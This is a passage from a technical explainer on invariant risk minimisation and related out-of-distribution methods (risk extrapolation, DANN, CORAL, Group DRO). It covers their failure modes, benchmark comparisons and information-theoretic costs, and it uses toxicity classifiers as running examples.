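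Other methods keep the ordinary loss but add a different penalty. Group DRO replaces the sum of the losses with the largest loss. In the table, *R*ᵉ is the risk in environment *e*, and λ, β and γ are weights the developer chooses.

| Method | What training minimises | Condition it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Σ *R*ᵉ + λ × squared gradients | The same *w* is best on Φ in every environment |
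| Risk extrapolation (V-REx) | Σ *R*ᵉ + β × variance of the risks | Equal risk in every environment |
| DANN | Σ *R*ᵉ − λ × loss of a second network that guesses the environment from Φ | The same *P*(Φ) in every environment |
| CORAL | Σ *R*ᵉ + λ × differences in the mean and covariance of Φ | The same mean and covariance of Φ in every environment |
| IRM with an information bottleneck | IRMv1 objective + γ × variance of Φ | The IRM condition, with as little variation in Φ as possible |
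| Group DRO | The largest *R*ᵉ | None |

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) is based on the idea that if a classifier's risk varies between training environments, it will probably vary more in environments that differ more. Making the training risks equal should then protect against larger shifts of the same kind. On Colored MNIST, the idealised classifier that uses both shape and colour has risks of 0.42 and 0.29 in the two training environments, while the one that uses shape alone has a risk of 0.56 in both. A strong penalty on the variance of the risks selects the shape classifier, even though its risk is higher in both environments.

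Krueger and colleagues first formulate the method as minimising the worst risk over weighted combinations of environments, where some weights can be negative. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), the variance penalty is a simpler version with a smoother optimisation problem. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues point out that this version lacked a theoretical justification and propose a slightly different penalty that they can analyse.

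Equal risk is a questionable goal for harm classifiers, because some platforms are harder to moderate than others. A predictor based on the insult is invariant across Forums C and D, so its IRM penalty is zero. But its average loss is 0.07 on Forum C and 0.18 on Forum D, because the insult is more common on D and comments that contain it are hard to judge. Risk extrapolation penalises this difference. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish underfitted environments from noisy ones and can force equally bad predictions everywhere. They consider IRM better suited to such cases, but argue that risk extrapolation offers some protection against covariate shift, which IRM ignores.

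The variance penalty also fails on the two news sites, because the ERM classifier that uses the mention has the same risk on both, so the variance of its risk is zero.

DANN and CORAL are feature-matching methods, which push Φ towards having the same distribution in every environment. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to predict from Φ which environment a text came from. The main network learns to classify texts while making the second network's predictions worse. If even a good predictor does no better than chance, Φ has the same distribution in every environment. CORAL (correlation alignment) needs no second network. It penalises differences between environments in the averages of the numbers in Φ and in how those numbers vary together (their covariance). Two distributions can share a mean and covariance and still differ, so CORAL enforces a weaker condition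 than DANN.

Both methods try to align features, and they share the weaknesses of that approach. For instance, neither penalises the use of colour in Colored MNIST, because half the images are red in every environment. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test environment, DANN scored 29.3% and CORAL 29.4% with the colours reversed, close to ERM's 30.0%. A variant of DANN that matches Φ separately within each class does penalise the use of colour, and Arjovsky and colleagues say that such methods could in principle solve the task as well as IRM. In practice, the variant scored 40.5%, well below IRM's 65.2%.

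IRM can fail to exclude an unstable feature when the stable features fully determine the label. If a comment's wording already determines whether it is harmful, adding the mention of a minority to the features Φ leaves *P*(*Y* | Φ) unchanged, so IRM permits it. The final classifier may then learn to use the mention, which could cause errors on a platform with unfamiliar wording. An information bottleneck penalises extra information. Wang and colleagues describe the version for IRM as a penalty on the variance of the features. A feature that varies from text to text adds to this penalty, so training tends to remove it if it doesn't improve predictions. If the penalty's weight γ is too large, training could also remove a stable feature that improves predictions only slightly.

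### Why Group DRO is different

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the risk of whichever group currently has the highest risk. Training can do this by giving more weight to groups with larger losses. Group DRO does not require the groups to have equal risks or the same best final classifier, and it keeps any feature that helps the worst group.

If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, the worse one is where colour is right 80% of the time. Colour is still the best single predictor there, so Group DRO keeps using it. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, the solution to this kind of problem is also a stationary point of an ordinary weighted average of the risks, meaning that small changes don't improve that average. In effect, Group DRO finds good weights for ERM. This protects against new mixtures of the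 training environments, but not against an environment more extreme than any of them. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test with the colours reversed, Group DRO scored 37.4% even with settings chosen on the test environment.

The choice of groups can change this considerably. A developer of a toxicity classifier could divide comments by label and by whether they mention a minority, which makes four groups. If the classifier relies on the mention, the group with the highest loss is likely to be harmless comments that mention the minority, or harmful ones that don't. Reducing the loss on those groups directly weakens that reliance. But the developer has to know in advance which feature is the problem and label it in the training data, whereas IRM needs only the source of each comment.

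### When nobody has labelled the environments

Many collections of harmful text don't record where each example came from, or they come from a single platform. A developer using IRM must then create environments. Splitting the data at random is useless, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because both halves have the same distribution and every feature looks invariant. Splitting by some other variable produces real differences but can destroy the stable relation. For example, if the developer separates reported comments from unreported ones, a borderline insult will be harmful more often in the reported group, because readers report comments partly for being harmful. The relation between wording and harm then looks unstable, even if moderators judge the same wording the same way in both groups.

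Environment inference tries to find a useful split automatically:

1. The developer trains an ordinary classifier with ERM and then freezes it.
2. An algorithm divides the training examples into two groups so that the frozen classifier violates invariance as badly as possible, for instance by maximising the IRMv1 penalty.
3. The developer treats the two groups as environments and trains a new classifier with IRM or a similar method.

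The reasoning is that ERM will have learned the shortcut, so the split that most exposes its reliance on it is one where the shortcut works in one group and fails in the other. If the two training environments of Colored MNIST are pooled and their environment labels removed, ERM mostly follows colour. Separating the images where colour matches the label from those where it doesn't makes colour always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while shape remains right 75% of the time in both. This contrast is far clearer than the one between colour's original accuracies of 80% and 90%, so IRM should find it easier to discard colour.

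The method can also do the opposite of what the developer wants. Suppose the label noise were 10%, so that shape was right 90% of the time and colour still 85%. ERM would rely mostly on shape. Splitting the images by whether the ERM classifier was right would make shape look completely unstable, while colour would be right 85% of the time in both groups. IRM would therefore discard shape and keep colour.

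The pooled data can't be used to tell these two cases apart, because in both of them two features predict the label imperfectly, one somewhat better than the other. The algorithm therefore depends on the assumption that the feature ERM relies on more is the unstable one. In harm classification, that assumption would be reasonable if the developer had seen the classifier flag harmless comments just for naming a group. It would be risky if most of the classifier's errors came from sarcasm or careless labels. The split would then separate easy comments from difficult or mislabelled ones, and the features that make the classifier accurate on the easy comments would look like shortcuts.

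## When training fails to find the invariant features

Even with correct environment labels and unlimited data, IRM can fail to find the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this with a simple model of how data arise. Each example has a label, *y*, which is +1 or −1 with the same probabilities in every environment, and two groups of features that depend on the label. In every environment, the invariant features average μ when *y* is +1 and −μ when it is −1. The environmental features average μₑ and −μₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. Both groups also contain normally distributed noise. The classifier sees only a text or image that mixes all these features together without losing any of them.

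The ideal classifier in this model makes the best use of the invariant features and ignores the environmental ones. Its accuracy is the same in every environment, however much μₑ changes.

### How unstable cues can combine into a stable one

Suppose first that everything is linear, so that the text is a weighted combination of the features and Φ is a weighted combination of the text. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, apart from unlucky coincidences, IRM then finds the ideal classifier if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the best solution that satisfies IRM's constraint relies on environmental features.

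A small example shows why. Two forums supply the training data, and half the comments on each are harmful. The classifier can use one invariant cue and two unstable ones, A and B, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives each cue's average among harmful comments. Among harmless comments, the averages have the opposite sign.

| | Invariant cue | Cue A | Cue B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
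| Forum 1 (training) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Forum 2 (training) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Forum 3 (new) | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A and B are each more informative on one forum than on the other. But their sum has the same average and noise on both, so a given sum implies the same probability of harm on either forum, and a representation that records the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. The sum alone gives 86% accuracy on the training forums, compared with 76% for the invariant cue. IRM's best solution uses both the sum and the invariant cue and reaches 90%. On Forum 3 its accuracy drops to 65%, while the invariant cue alone would still give 76%. ERM with a linear classifier would learn exactly the same weights, so IRM has no advantage over it in this example.

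Adding Forum 3 to the training data would solve the problem, because no weighted sum of A and B is equally informative on all three forums. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the unstable cues must satisfy. Once there are more equations than cues, the only solution is to set all those weights to zero.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few environments, a classifier can satisfy the constraint using environmental features alone. This classifier makes fewer errors than the ideal one in any training environment where the combined environmental features are more informative than the invariant features, provided that the two labels are not too unequal in frequency. The sum of A and B is an example of such a combination. The classifier is more likely to outperform the ideal one when environmental features greatly outnumber environments.

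Text almost certainly has too many independent unstable properties, such as topic, dialect or formatting, for the number of platforms a developer can get data from. The standard version of BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, and nobody knows how many of these properties those numbers encode. If there were 50, a developer would need data from 51 platforms. Even the 18 datasets in Fomin's collection would be enough for only 17.

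This threshold applies when the goal is to do well in the worst environment the model allows. On a new forum where A and B behaved much as they did on the first two, the classifier that uses them would still be about 90% accurate and beat the ideal classifier.

### A network that is invariant only on familiar data

Neural networks are not linear, and for them Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. They construct a classifier that treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently:

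1. Draw a ball around the centre of each class in each training environment, in the space of environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, use every feature, as ERM would.

The developer would need an enormous amount of training data to distinguish this classifier from the ideal one. With 100 environmental features and balls whose radius is about 1.4 times the typical distance between an example and its centre, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside the balls, by the formula in the proof. The IRMv1 penalty depends on the square of that fraction, so it is negligible. The few examples outside the balls slightly lower the ordinary loss.

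In a new environment whose centres lie far enough outside all the balls, the classifier behaves like ERM on nearly every example. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also reversed strongly enough there, the classifier is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time. The same construction shows that risk extrapolation and several other alternatives to IRM can fail in the same way.

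The proof shows that such a classifier exists and that the IRMv1 objective doesn't rule it out, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues also note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that a network can in effect memorise them. More varied training data would close the gaps between the balls, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM or Group DRO should then do just as well.

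Toyota and Fukumizu's guarantee for IRM assumes that every representation that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere. The sum of A and B is invariant in training but not everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

### When IRMv1 relies on a shortcut more than ERM does

The news-site example showed that IRMv1 can keep an unstable feature. Kamath and colleagues show that it can also increase a classifier's reliance on one. They reduce Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour. Shape fails to match the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour fails to match it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

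The comparison covers three classifiers: ERM, IRM with its full constraint, and the classifier that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight λ grows without limit. Predictions range from −1 to +1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | ERM | Full IRM | IRMv1 with very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if shape and colour both indicate +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction if shape indicates +1 and colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
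| Loss in the two training environments | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Loss with colour reversed | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Full IRM learns a classifier that ignores colour and has the same loss in every environment. IRMv1 learns a classifier that depends on colour more than ERM's does, and its loss is higher than ERM's when the correlation between colour and the label reverses.

This happens because the penalty is weak and checks only overall confidence. In both training environments, the IRMv1 classifier is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel exactly, and would do so in any environment where shape is wrong 10% of the time, however reliable colour is, so adding such environments doesn't expose the problem. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 approaches the same classifier with any number of additional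 training environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time.

All three classifiers choose the label that shape indicates, so all three are 90% accurate even with colour reversed. But their scores differ, which matters to anyone who sets a threshold. Suppose +1 means harmful and the operator acts on texts with at least a 70% probability of harm. When shape indicates harm and colour doesn't, ERM gives a probability of 72% and IRMv1 gives 65%. With colour reversed, ERM would flag 90% of harmful texts at that threshold and IRMv1 would flag 9%.

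The failure was milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates, ERM and IRMv1 did about equally badly. IRMv1 did noticeably worse than ERM only when the network processed the greyscale digit and the colour separately, a setup closer to the two-input model.

Full IRM can also choose the worse of two invariant features. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each predict the label in the same way everywhere, but no invariant classifier can use both. IRM picks the one with the lower training loss. In new environments, that feature takes its uninformative value more often, and the other would have done better. In moderation, the equivalent would be a slur that always implies the same probability of harm but hardly occurs on the new platform. The difference in this example is small, with a loss of at most 0.50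 instead of 0.47, and Kamath and colleagues don't compare either classifier with ERM.

### Representations that identify the source

IRM's condition covers only the values of Φ that environments share, so a network can satisfy it without learning invariant features by giving comments from each platform values that never occur on the others. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Colored MNIST that makes this easy. The positive label applies to 90% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. Positive images are mostly green in the first and mostly blue in the second, while negative images are mostly red in both. Colour is therefore a strong predictor of both the environment and the label.

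As the link with colour strengthened from 80% to 90%, IRM's accuracy in a new environment fell from 58% to 49% and ERM's fell from 30% to 25%. A network given only greyscale images scored about 73%. Adding a class-conditional alignment penalty, which discourages source-specific representations, raised IRM's accuracy to 70% with the 80% link but made no difference with the 90% link.

Unequal base rates may explain part of this, because they make shape violate IRM's condition, as the insult does on Forums A and B. Shape probably still satisfies class-conditional alignment, which would help to explain why the extra penalty worked. But when Guo and colleagues balanced the labels within each environment, which should make shape invariant again, IRM did no better. The source-specific colours must therefore be a separate problem.

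Collections of harmful text can be more extreme than this test. In Fomin's single-label datasets, formatting alone can be enough to predict the label, and if the formats don't overlap, comparing the datasets can't show that formatting is an unstable feature.

### Too little data, or too large a network

Exact invariance is nearly impossible to achieve with real samples, because a feature that has the same relation to the label on three platforms will still have a slightly different measured relation in each finite sample. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments. When shape predicts the wrong label exactly 25% of the time in each, IRM finds the right classifier. They then change these error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as sampling might, and make similarly small changes for colour. Now the only classifier that satisfies the strict form of IRMv1's constraint is the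 one that gives every input the same neutral score.

A finite λ allows small differences, but if λ is too large for the amount of data, training discards the invariant feature along with the shortcut. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ may need to grow with the dataset, and they know of no principled way to set it.

A network with enough parameters creates a different problem because it can memorise its training examples, including the mislabelled ones. Guo and colleagues show that the IRMv1 penalty is zero for a representation that predicts every label perfectly. They describe this as a desirable solution, which it would be if the predictions were also right on new data. When a network memorises its training examples, its training loss and penalty both approach zero whatever features it uses, so the penalty can no longer remove a shortcut.

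Memorising wrong labels can itself reduce accuracy in new settings. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports tests on satellite images with noisy labels and an unstable feature. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise. Annotators often disagree about harm, so developers of harm classifiers have reason to stop training early whether or not they use IRM.

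### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

Experiments are needed to show how often the failures described by the theory occur. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, to compare training methods. Most of the datasets contain the same kinds of object in several styles or places. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, leaving out one environment at a time from training, and gave ERM and eight alternatives the same architecture and number of tuning attempts.

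The table gives the average out-of-distribution accuracy over the seven datasets for each way of choosing settings. MMD is another feature-matching method.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | CORAL, 67.2% |
| Training environments left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | MMD, 64.7% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | MMD, 69.4% |

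No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it averaged 70.2% compared with ERM's 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69%, compared with about 71% for ERM.

ERM also outperformed the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). Augmentation is a way of removing features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured images learns not to depend on colour, but the developer has to guess which features to disturb.

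*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites DomainBed as evidence that earlier gains in the field came mostly from inconsistent evaluation. IRM still trails ERM on PACS, where *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists IRM at 81.1% and ERM at 83.8%. Several newer methods score above 85%, and the best reaches 87.3%. Some of these combine specialised subnetworks, so their gains may come from network design rather than invariance.

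Researchers disagree about which row of the table matters most. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it valid to compare methods using settings chosen on the test environment, because a method for unseen environments shouldn't need data from them. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that choosing settings this way is more realistic, since few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on at least a small sample from its destination. Moderation teams could often label a few hundred comments from a new platform, but they could also use those comments to adjust an ERM classifier, so a fair comparison would include that option.

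### Planted and natural shortcuts in language

DomainBed contains only images, but Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021, *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*) tested IRMv1 on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Classifiers for this task often learn shortcuts. For instance, annotators tended to use words such as "not" when writing hypotheses that contradicted the premise, so a classifier can guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

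The first experiment used an artificial language of single letters with a planted shortcut. When the shortcut reversed, IRM scored 100% and ERM scored 0%. The second fine-tuned BERT on real sentences with a planted marker word. When the marker always pointed to the wrong label, IRM scored 83.5% and ERM 79.2%, while a model trained without any markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the loss caused by the marker.

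For natural shortcuts, the researchers first had to construct the environments. They trained a second model on the hypothesis alone and recorded which examples it labelled correctly. They then mixed the examples so that, where the shortcut gave a confident answer, it was right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. This requires the developer to know the shortcut in advance.

| Accuracy with the natural shortcut | ERM | IRM |
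|---|---|---|
| Examples where the shortcut is right | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| Examples where the shortcut is wrong | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Examples where the shortcut gives no clear answer | 84.5% | 82.6% |

IRM gained 2.5 points where the shortcut was wrong and lost 6 where it was right. IRM would therefore be more accurate overall on examples where the shortcut applies only if the shortcut were wrong on more than about 70% of them. The gain is also similar to the variation between training runs. Results were similar for a second natural shortcut, based on how many words the two sentences share.

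IRM did no better than ERM on two outside test sets for the same task, and did worse on one. Dranker and colleagues suggest that those test sets contain somewhat different shortcuts. If so, IRM reduces reliance only on the shortcut that varies between its training environments.

They also varied the conditions one at a time. IRM tended to beat ERM when the shortcut applied to many examples, predicted the label strongly and appeared in a large training set. When any of these conditions was missing, ERM usually did better. The main experiments used roughly 250,000 to 300,000 training examples. With about half that many or fewer, the accuracy of some IRM runs fell to near chance, apparently because training had produced a representation that gives every input the same score. A developer can at least detect this failure without data from the new environment, because accuracy on the training data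 falls too.

### Can the benchmarks show a benefit?

DomainBed would be weak evidence against invariance methods if its datasets contained no harmful shortcuts, because a method that discards unstable features can only lose accuracy on a test where those features remain useful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, changing the environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to labels. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of several earlier benchmarks and describes Colored MNIST as too simple to represent real shortcuts.

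Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. On many popular benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If relying on shortcuts seriously reduced accuracy in the new environment, models that exploited them fully should be more accurate in-distribution and less accurate out-of-distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test, so ERM's success on them is weak evidence of its robustness to shortcuts.

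Averaging can also hide a harmful shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for groups of related examples on which the pattern reverses. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Any such search will find a few examples by chance, so the size of the groups is stronger evidence than their existence. For a moderation team, such a group might be comments written in one dialect, and a platform-wide average would hide the classifier's errors on them.

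*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard image benchmarks are not very distinct, and that CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, does well on these benchmarks without further training. CLIP may already have seen similar or identical images. Guard models built on large language models could have the same advantage on public datasets of harmful text.

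These objections weaken the case against invariance methods but don't show that the methods work. That would require them to beat ERM where a shortcut fails, and their gains there have been modest. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested several methods on medical data with planted shortcuts. The methods improved significantly on ERM only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, they remained far behind an ERM model trained on data without the shortcut. Fomin's prompt classifiers also have a clear gap, and seven standard corrections failed to close it.

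## How much predictive information invariance discards

A classifier that relies on invariant features alone ignores every unstable feature, including any that would have helped on the platform where the developer deploys it. How much predictive information the classifier loses this way depends on the features and not on the training method, so even a perfect version of IRM would lose it.

### The cost in bits

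Information theory measures uncertainty about a label in bits. If half of all texts are harmful, the label of an unseen text has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. If 2% are harmful, it has only 0.14 bits, because "harmless" is nearly always the right guess. The mutual information between the label *Y* and some features *C*, written *I*(*Y*; *C*), is how much knowing *C* reduces this uncertainty on average. It is zero if *C* and *Y* are independent.

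Mutual information also limits how well training can do. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that the lowest average logarithmic loss any classifier can reach with a given representation is the uncertainty of the label minus the mutual information between the label and the representation, all measured in bits. A feature that adds 0.1 bits of mutual information can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.1 bits.

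Let *C* be the invariant features and *S* the unstable ones. The information cost of invariance is

*I*(*Y*; *S* | *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *C*, *S*) − *I*(*Y*; *C*),

which is what *S* adds for a classifier that already has *C*. If *S* only repeats what *C* shows, discarding it costs nothing, however well *S* predicts the label by itself.

For example, suppose half the texts are harmful and there are two yes-or-no cues. *C* agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, and *S* agrees with it 85% of the time in the pooled training data. The two cues' errors are independent given the label. Colored MNIST has the same proportions, with shape as *C* and colour as *S*.

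| Features used | Information about the label | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *C* only | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| *S* only | 0.39 bits | 85% |
| Both | 0.49 bits | 85% |

Invariance discards 0.30 of the 0.49 bits of predictive information available, or about 60%. The figures for the separate cues add up to more than 0.49 bits because some of the cues' information overlaps.

The best classifier that uses both cues gives a 94% probability of harm when both indicate harm, 65% when only *S* does, 35% when only *C* does and 6% when neither does. With a threshold of 50%, it always predicts what *S* indicates, and *C* affects only its confidence. Its accuracy in a new environment is therefore the rate at which *S* agrees with the label there. It is more accurate than the invariant classifier wherever that rate is above 75%, and has a lower loss wherever the rate is above about 70%.

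*S*'s agreement with the label could thus fall from 85% to 76%, and the joint classifier would lose nine points of accuracy but still be better than the invariant classifier. A drop in accuracy on a new platform shows that the developer should have used invariant features only if it is large. If *S* agreed with the label only 10% of the time, as colour does in the Colored MNIST test, the joint classifier's loss would be 2.0 bits, twice that of a classifier that gives every text a 50% chance of being harmful. The invariant classifier's loss would stay at 0.81 bits.

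### The cost in missed harmful texts

Harmful texts rarely make up half of what moderators see, and moderators care most about recall at a low false-positive rate. To express the loss in those terms, suppose that *C* and *S* are scores instead of yes-or-no cues. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of *C* is 0 for harmless texts and 1.5 for harmful ones, and the mean of *S* is 0 for harmless texts and 2 for harmful ones.

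The best way to combine *C* and *S* is the weighted sum (1.5*C* + 2*S*)/2.5. This combined score also has a standard deviation of 1, and its class averages differ by √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5.

A false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. The average harmful text has a combined score slightly above this threshold, so recall is 57%. With *C* alone, the average harmful text scores 0.83 below the threshold, so recall is 20%. On a forum with 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 are harmful, the combined classifier would catch about 1,140 harmful comments and the invariant one about 410. Each would also flag 980 harmless comments.

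Now suppose the operator moves the combined classifier to a platform where *S* behaves differently, and keeps the threshold.

| Behaviour of *S* on the new platform | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 57% | 1% |
| Averages 1 for all texts | 27% | 6% |
| Averages 2 for all texts | 57% | 23% |
| Averages 0 for all texts | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed: 2 for harmless texts, 0 for harmful | 8% | 23% |
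| *C* alone, on any of these platforms | 20% | 1% |

In the three middle rows, *S* no longer predicts the label, but the consequences differ greatly. The row where *S* averages 2 resembles the site where members of a minority talk among themselves, since a feature that used to signal harm now appears everywhere. An operator would soon notice its 23% false-positive rate from the volume of flagged comments. The failure in the row where *S* averages 0 is harder to detect, because the only symptom is that the classifier flags fewer comments than before.

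Resetting the threshold reduces false positives but doesn't restore the missing signal. If *S* is useless and the operator brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, the combined classifier has a recall of 8%, compared with 20% for *C* alone, because *S* now adds only noise. But with a reset threshold, the combined score beats *C* as long as the averages of *S* for the two classes remain more than 0.75 apart, compared with 2 in training. *S* can therefore lose more than half its strength before the invariant classifier becomes the better choice.

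### The cost of aligning features when base rates differ

When base rates differ, the feature alignment that DANN and similar methods aim for guarantees errors, even if the text itself determines the label perfectly. The argument has three steps:

1. If Φ has the same distribution in two environments, any classifier that uses only Φ flags the same share of texts, *q*, in both.
2. In an environment with base rate *b*, the difference *q* − *b* equals the share of texts that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |*q* − *b*|.
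3. The errors in the two environments therefore add up to at least |*q* − *b*₁| + |*q* − *b*₂|, which is never less than |*b*₁ − *b*₂|.

Forums A and B, from the earlier example, have base rates of 2% and 11%, so under perfect alignment a classifier's error rates on the two forums must add up to at least 9 percentage points. A classifier that flags nothing has error rates of 2% and 11%, which add up to 13 points. A perfectly aligned classifier can therefore improve on that total by at most 4 points.

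The developer can choose where the errors fall. A classifier that flags 2% of comments on both forums could be perfect on Forum A, but it would catch at most 18% of the harmful comments on Forum B. One that flags 11% on both could be perfect on Forum B, but it would flag at least 9% of the harmless comments on Forum A.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound of this type for any method that aligns features, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates their result that if alignment is perfect and the classifier makes no errors in the training environment, its error rate in the new environment is at least half the divergence between the label distributions. For Forums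 A and B, that minimum is only about 1 percentage point, so the bound based on base rates is much stronger here.

The base-rate version comes from research on fairness, where the environments are demographic groups and alignment means flagging the same share of each group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that better alignment raises the lower bound on the combined error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds that at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in base rates. For the two forums, that minimum is 4.5 percentage points.

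The loss can also be measured in bits. If the forums are equally large, their pooled labels have 0.35 bits of uncertainty. Even the best aligned representation must represent 9% of texts in a way that does not distinguish harmful texts on Forum B from harmless texts on Forum A. A classifier that doesn't know the forum can do no better than chance on those texts, so at least 0.09 bits of uncertainty remain, and alignment has discarded about a quarter of the information.

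Aligning the features within each class as well would remove the remaining signal, for the reason given earlier. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the same result for group information and derives the best possible tradeoff between fairness and predictive signal. The gap between the base rates determines how quickly the signal falls as the features become fairer.

Equal base rates reduce the bound to zero but don't make alignment safe. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each text is a single number. In the training environment, the numbers range from −1 to 0, and those in the upper half are labeled positive. In the new environment, they range from 1 to 2, and those in the lower half are labeled positive. A simple rule, "positive between −0.5 and 1.5", classifies every text correctly in both environments. A representation that shifts both ranges to lie between 0 and 1 aligns them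 perfectly, but it places the positives of one environment on top of the negatives of the other. Any classifier that uses this representation has error rates that add up to 100% across the two environments, so lowering its error rate in training raises it by the same amount in the new environment.

A developer with no labels from the new environment can't detect the error caused by discarding predictive information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) attributes this error to representations that map different inputs to the same value, and calls it unobservable. The error may also be larger in the new environment than in the old one.

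### Measuring losses and gains when a shortcut reverses

How large are these losses in practice, and what does a developer gain in return? Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured both for text classifiers. They used three collections with balanced labels: book reviews that readers found helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and descriptions of thrillers and romances. For each collection, they created three kinds of shortcut:

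- Label-generated: they inserted a neutral word throughout the text, such as "moon" or "sun", that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- Confounding: a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word reflected that variable less reliably in one environment than in the other.
- Selection: they inserted nothing, but chose the texts so that an existing property, such as length or star rating, matched the label 70% or 90% of the time.

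The test environment reversed the shortcut completely. ERM and IRMv1 adjusted exactly the same weights, those of a final linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

The last column of the table is calculated from the reported results. It gives the share of deployed texts that would have to come from the reversed environment for the two methods to be equally accurate, if the rest resembled the training data.

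| Shortcut | Collection | IRM's loss in-distribution | IRM's gain when reversed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 5.6 points | 55.5 points | 9% |
| Label-generated | News | 4.1 | 38.1 | 10% |
| Label-generated | Films | 2.2 | 58.1 | 4% |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 3.6 | 13.7 | 21% |
| Confounding | News | 11.7 | 45.5 | 20% |
| Confounding | Films | 2.2 | 6.9 | 24% |
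| Selection | Book reviews | 5.5 | 17.7 | 24% |
| Selection | News | 4.5 | 8.0 | 36% |
| Selection | Films | 7.8 | 49.2 | 14% |

In all nine cases, IRM lost accuracy in-distribution and gained accuracy when the shortcut reversed. The gains were usually much larger than the losses, so IRM would be a reasonable choice if even a quarter of deployed texts came from an environment like the reversed one. But if the shortcut only weakened, IRM could gain little accuracy or lose some, as in the example with *C* and *S*.

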